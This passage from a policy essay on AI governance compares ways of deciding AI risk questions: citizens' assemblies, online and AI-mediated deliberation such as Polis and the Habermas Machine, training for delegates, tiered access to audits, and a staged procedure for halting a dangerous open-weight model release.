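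The suspension let the citizens take their time without any reactor being finished before they decided, and the deadline limited the cost. They chose the less cautious option, although a majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The exercise changed what the government did, but we can't tell from it whether the decision made anyone safer.

Assemblies have had less influence on AI. In early 2024 Belgium's government asked 60 randomly selected residents for their views on AI, to inform its presidency of the EU Council. By then, negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act, so the residents could not affect them.

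A government can also ignore or weaken what an assembly recommends. In 2019, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on the climate proposals of an assembly of 150 citizens "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them.

Most assemblies include only residents of one country. In 2021 the Global Assembly, an independent project, chose 100 people by lot from around the world, many of them poor, and supported them through 68 hours of online discussion of the climate crisis over 11 weeks. They presented a declaration at that year's UN climate summit, but it had little visible effect on the negotiations. So organisers can include people from the poorest countries in about three months, but such a group needs a government or company to agree beforehand to act on its advice.

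Recruiting the members in advance would save time. Since 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent council of randomly selected citizens that chooses subjects for new assemblies and follows up on their recommendations. A permanent assembly on AI could learn the basics before anyone needed its view. Long-serving members might become insiders, though, so governments would have to replace them regularly.

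### Online and AI-assisted deliberation

Online tools can involve far more people in less time. On Polis, a widely used tool, people write short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that are popular in every group.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. They turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution" and trained a small research model on it. According to *The people's AI will strengthen, not scupper, democracy* in The Strategist, this model was as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own rules and showed less social bias. That account comes from Taiwan's digital ministry, which was a partner in the project. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability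 rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments on the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In small groups, people in Britain each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The group criticised the statement with the best predicted ranking overall, and the AI revised it.

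Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. That is useful for people who must agree on a text quickly, but a group could still unite behind a statement that badly underestimates a danger.

Later work has moved closer to policy. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, asked members of the public to read short stories about AI harming the news media, then suggest who should do what about it. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 228 suggestions covering ten kinds of harm. A second group rated how far they agreed with each suggestion and how urgent it was, and a language model turned the results into one-page summaries for policymakers.

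This method brings officials many ideas quickly. But judging from the number of suggestions, only about 40 people took part in the first survey. AI wrote the stories they responded to, so anyone who relies on this method should check whether the stories steered people towards particular answers.

In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from various countries how its models should respond to contested requests, compared their answers with its published rules for model behaviour, and revised some of those rules. It also listed suggestions it had not adopted. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to accept, so it consulted the participants without sharing power with them.

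None of these exercises is known to have changed a decision about catastrophic AI risk, and most didn't ask about one. An online consultation could ask people what chance of disaster they would accept in return for faster medical progress, but nobody seems to have promised to act on the answer.

Language is another obstacle to doing this worldwide. The UN panel gives examples from Tigrinya, which at least seven million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An AI mediator that relied on such translations could misreport a Tigrinya speaker's views on biological weapons without anyone else in the discussion noticing. Organisers would need fluent speakers to check the software's output, which would use up some of the time it saves.

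### Money, languages and training

Countries need technical expertise, as well as a seat at meetings, to judge what they hear there. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) examined how prepared 24 countries were and found that most were fairly strong on institutions but weaker on technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

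Getting people to meetings is fairly cheap. If a trip to Geneva or New York costs $10,000, sending two delegates from each of the 118 countries that had been outside every major AI initiative would cost about $2.4 million. Interpretation helps delegates who can't negotiate in English, although the UN's six official languages leave out most of the world's people.

Expertise probably matters more than attendance, though it takes longer to build. A fund run by the WHO and the UN's food agency began in 2004 by helping poorer countries attend meetings on international food standards. In its second phase, from 2016, it shifted towards strengthening those countries' own food standards offices. Delegates who can consult a laboratory at home can challenge claims they would otherwise have to take on trust.

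For AI, training could include placements at safety institutes and joint exercises like the one Kenya took part in. A government could begin these years before a crisis, so they need not delay any decision. Training can fail if the trainees leave. A Kenyan official who learns to test frontier models can earn much more at an AI company, so donors would also have to help pay for jobs at home. A company that pays for the training could also influence which risks the delegates learn to worry about.

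### Tiered access to sensitive information

Outsiders need evidence to check a decision, but some of it is dangerous to share, as the bird flu research was. Governments can give different groups different levels of access to such evidence.

The Illinois law already gives the public a summary and a redacted copy of each audit. The largest developers must also give the emergency management agency a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. The developer keeps the full audit for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. Even the agency and the state's attorney general normally receive the redacted version, so a company could remove the most worrying passage before either of them saw it. The law gives other countries no more access than the public.

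A treaty could add a level of access for vetted experts from other countries, including those without AI companies. These experts could test a model on a secure computer without being able to copy it. The African countries have proposed something similar for pathogens, according to Cullinan. Under their plan, samples and data would stay with the country or region they came from, and manufacturers would sign contracts before using them.

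Whoever holds the material can still cut off access in a dispute, so a treaty would need to set a deadline for the holder to reply and name who decides if it refuses. Vetting may also exclude the people the arrangement was meant to include if governments approve only citizens of friendly countries. An independent body could do the vetting under published criteria, with a right of appeal.

### Choosing a procedure

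Qiao and colleagues recommend matching the response to how urgent a danger is and how easily people can reverse the damage. Where the damage could be widespread and hard to undo, they want developers to test models before release, with limits set in advance and ways to shut a system down. The next table adds a third consideration, who has the relevant knowledge.

| Decision | Time available | Can people undo a mistake? | Who has the knowledge? | Suitable procedure |
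|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to stop a suspect release | Hours | A halt, yes; an open-weight release, no | Testers and security specialists | A regulator acts alone, within limits agreed earlier |
| What incidents companies must report | Months | Yes | Developers, agencies and users | A provisional rule, with a deadline to answer comments |
| How to audit developers | One to two years | Mostly | A few specialists | A staged law |
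| How to stop the spread of dangerous biological tools | Years, if countries restrict them meanwhile | No, once someone publishes one | Biologists, and officials in every country | A treaty that starts early, with later protocols |
| How much catastrophic risk to accept | Months, before any emergency | Only partly | No group has special authority | A citizens' assembly |

Suppose a company plans to publish an open-weight model on Friday, and on Wednesday an outside tester reports that it gives working instructions for making a virus more contagious. Halting the release delays a useful product if the tester is wrong, but if the tester is right and nobody acts, anyone can download the model and no one can recall it.

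A regulator can roughly compare the harm from halting a safe release with the harm from allowing a dangerous one. Suppose a two-week halt would cost the company and its users $100 million, and a pandemic would cost at least $100 billion. The halt is then worth it if publishing the model has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing such a pandemic. The regulator doesn't need to be sure the tester is right, and there is no time to ask the public.

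Other people can still take part before and after the halt:

- **A year earlier.** A citizens' assembly recommends how much risk is too much. After consulting other countries, the legislature sets the limit and gives a named regulator the power to enforce it.
- **Within hours.** The regulator checks the tester's evidence and orders a 14-day halt. The company has to protect its copies of the model from theft.
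- **Within three days.** The regulator tells a contact in every other government what kind of danger it has found, leaving out the instructions.
- **Within 14 days.** Vetted experts, some from countries without AI companies, examine the evidence on a secure computer. They decide by majority vote whether to extend the halt, so no single member can end it or keep it going.
- **Within 90 days.** The regulator publishes what it safely can, hears from the public and the company, and makes a lasting decision. The halt stays in place until then, and if the regulator misses the deadline, the company can ask a court to lift it.

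This plan could fail in several ways. A developer in another country might publish a similar model the following week. The company might keep using the model internally, which could be just as dangerous if the problem were loss of control. A regulator that orders too many halts could lose public support, so someone would need to record how many turned out to be unnecessary.

The Illinois law doesn't provide for this kind of halt. It relies mainly on fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which a large developer could easily afford. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, but the order would come too late if people had already downloaded copies.
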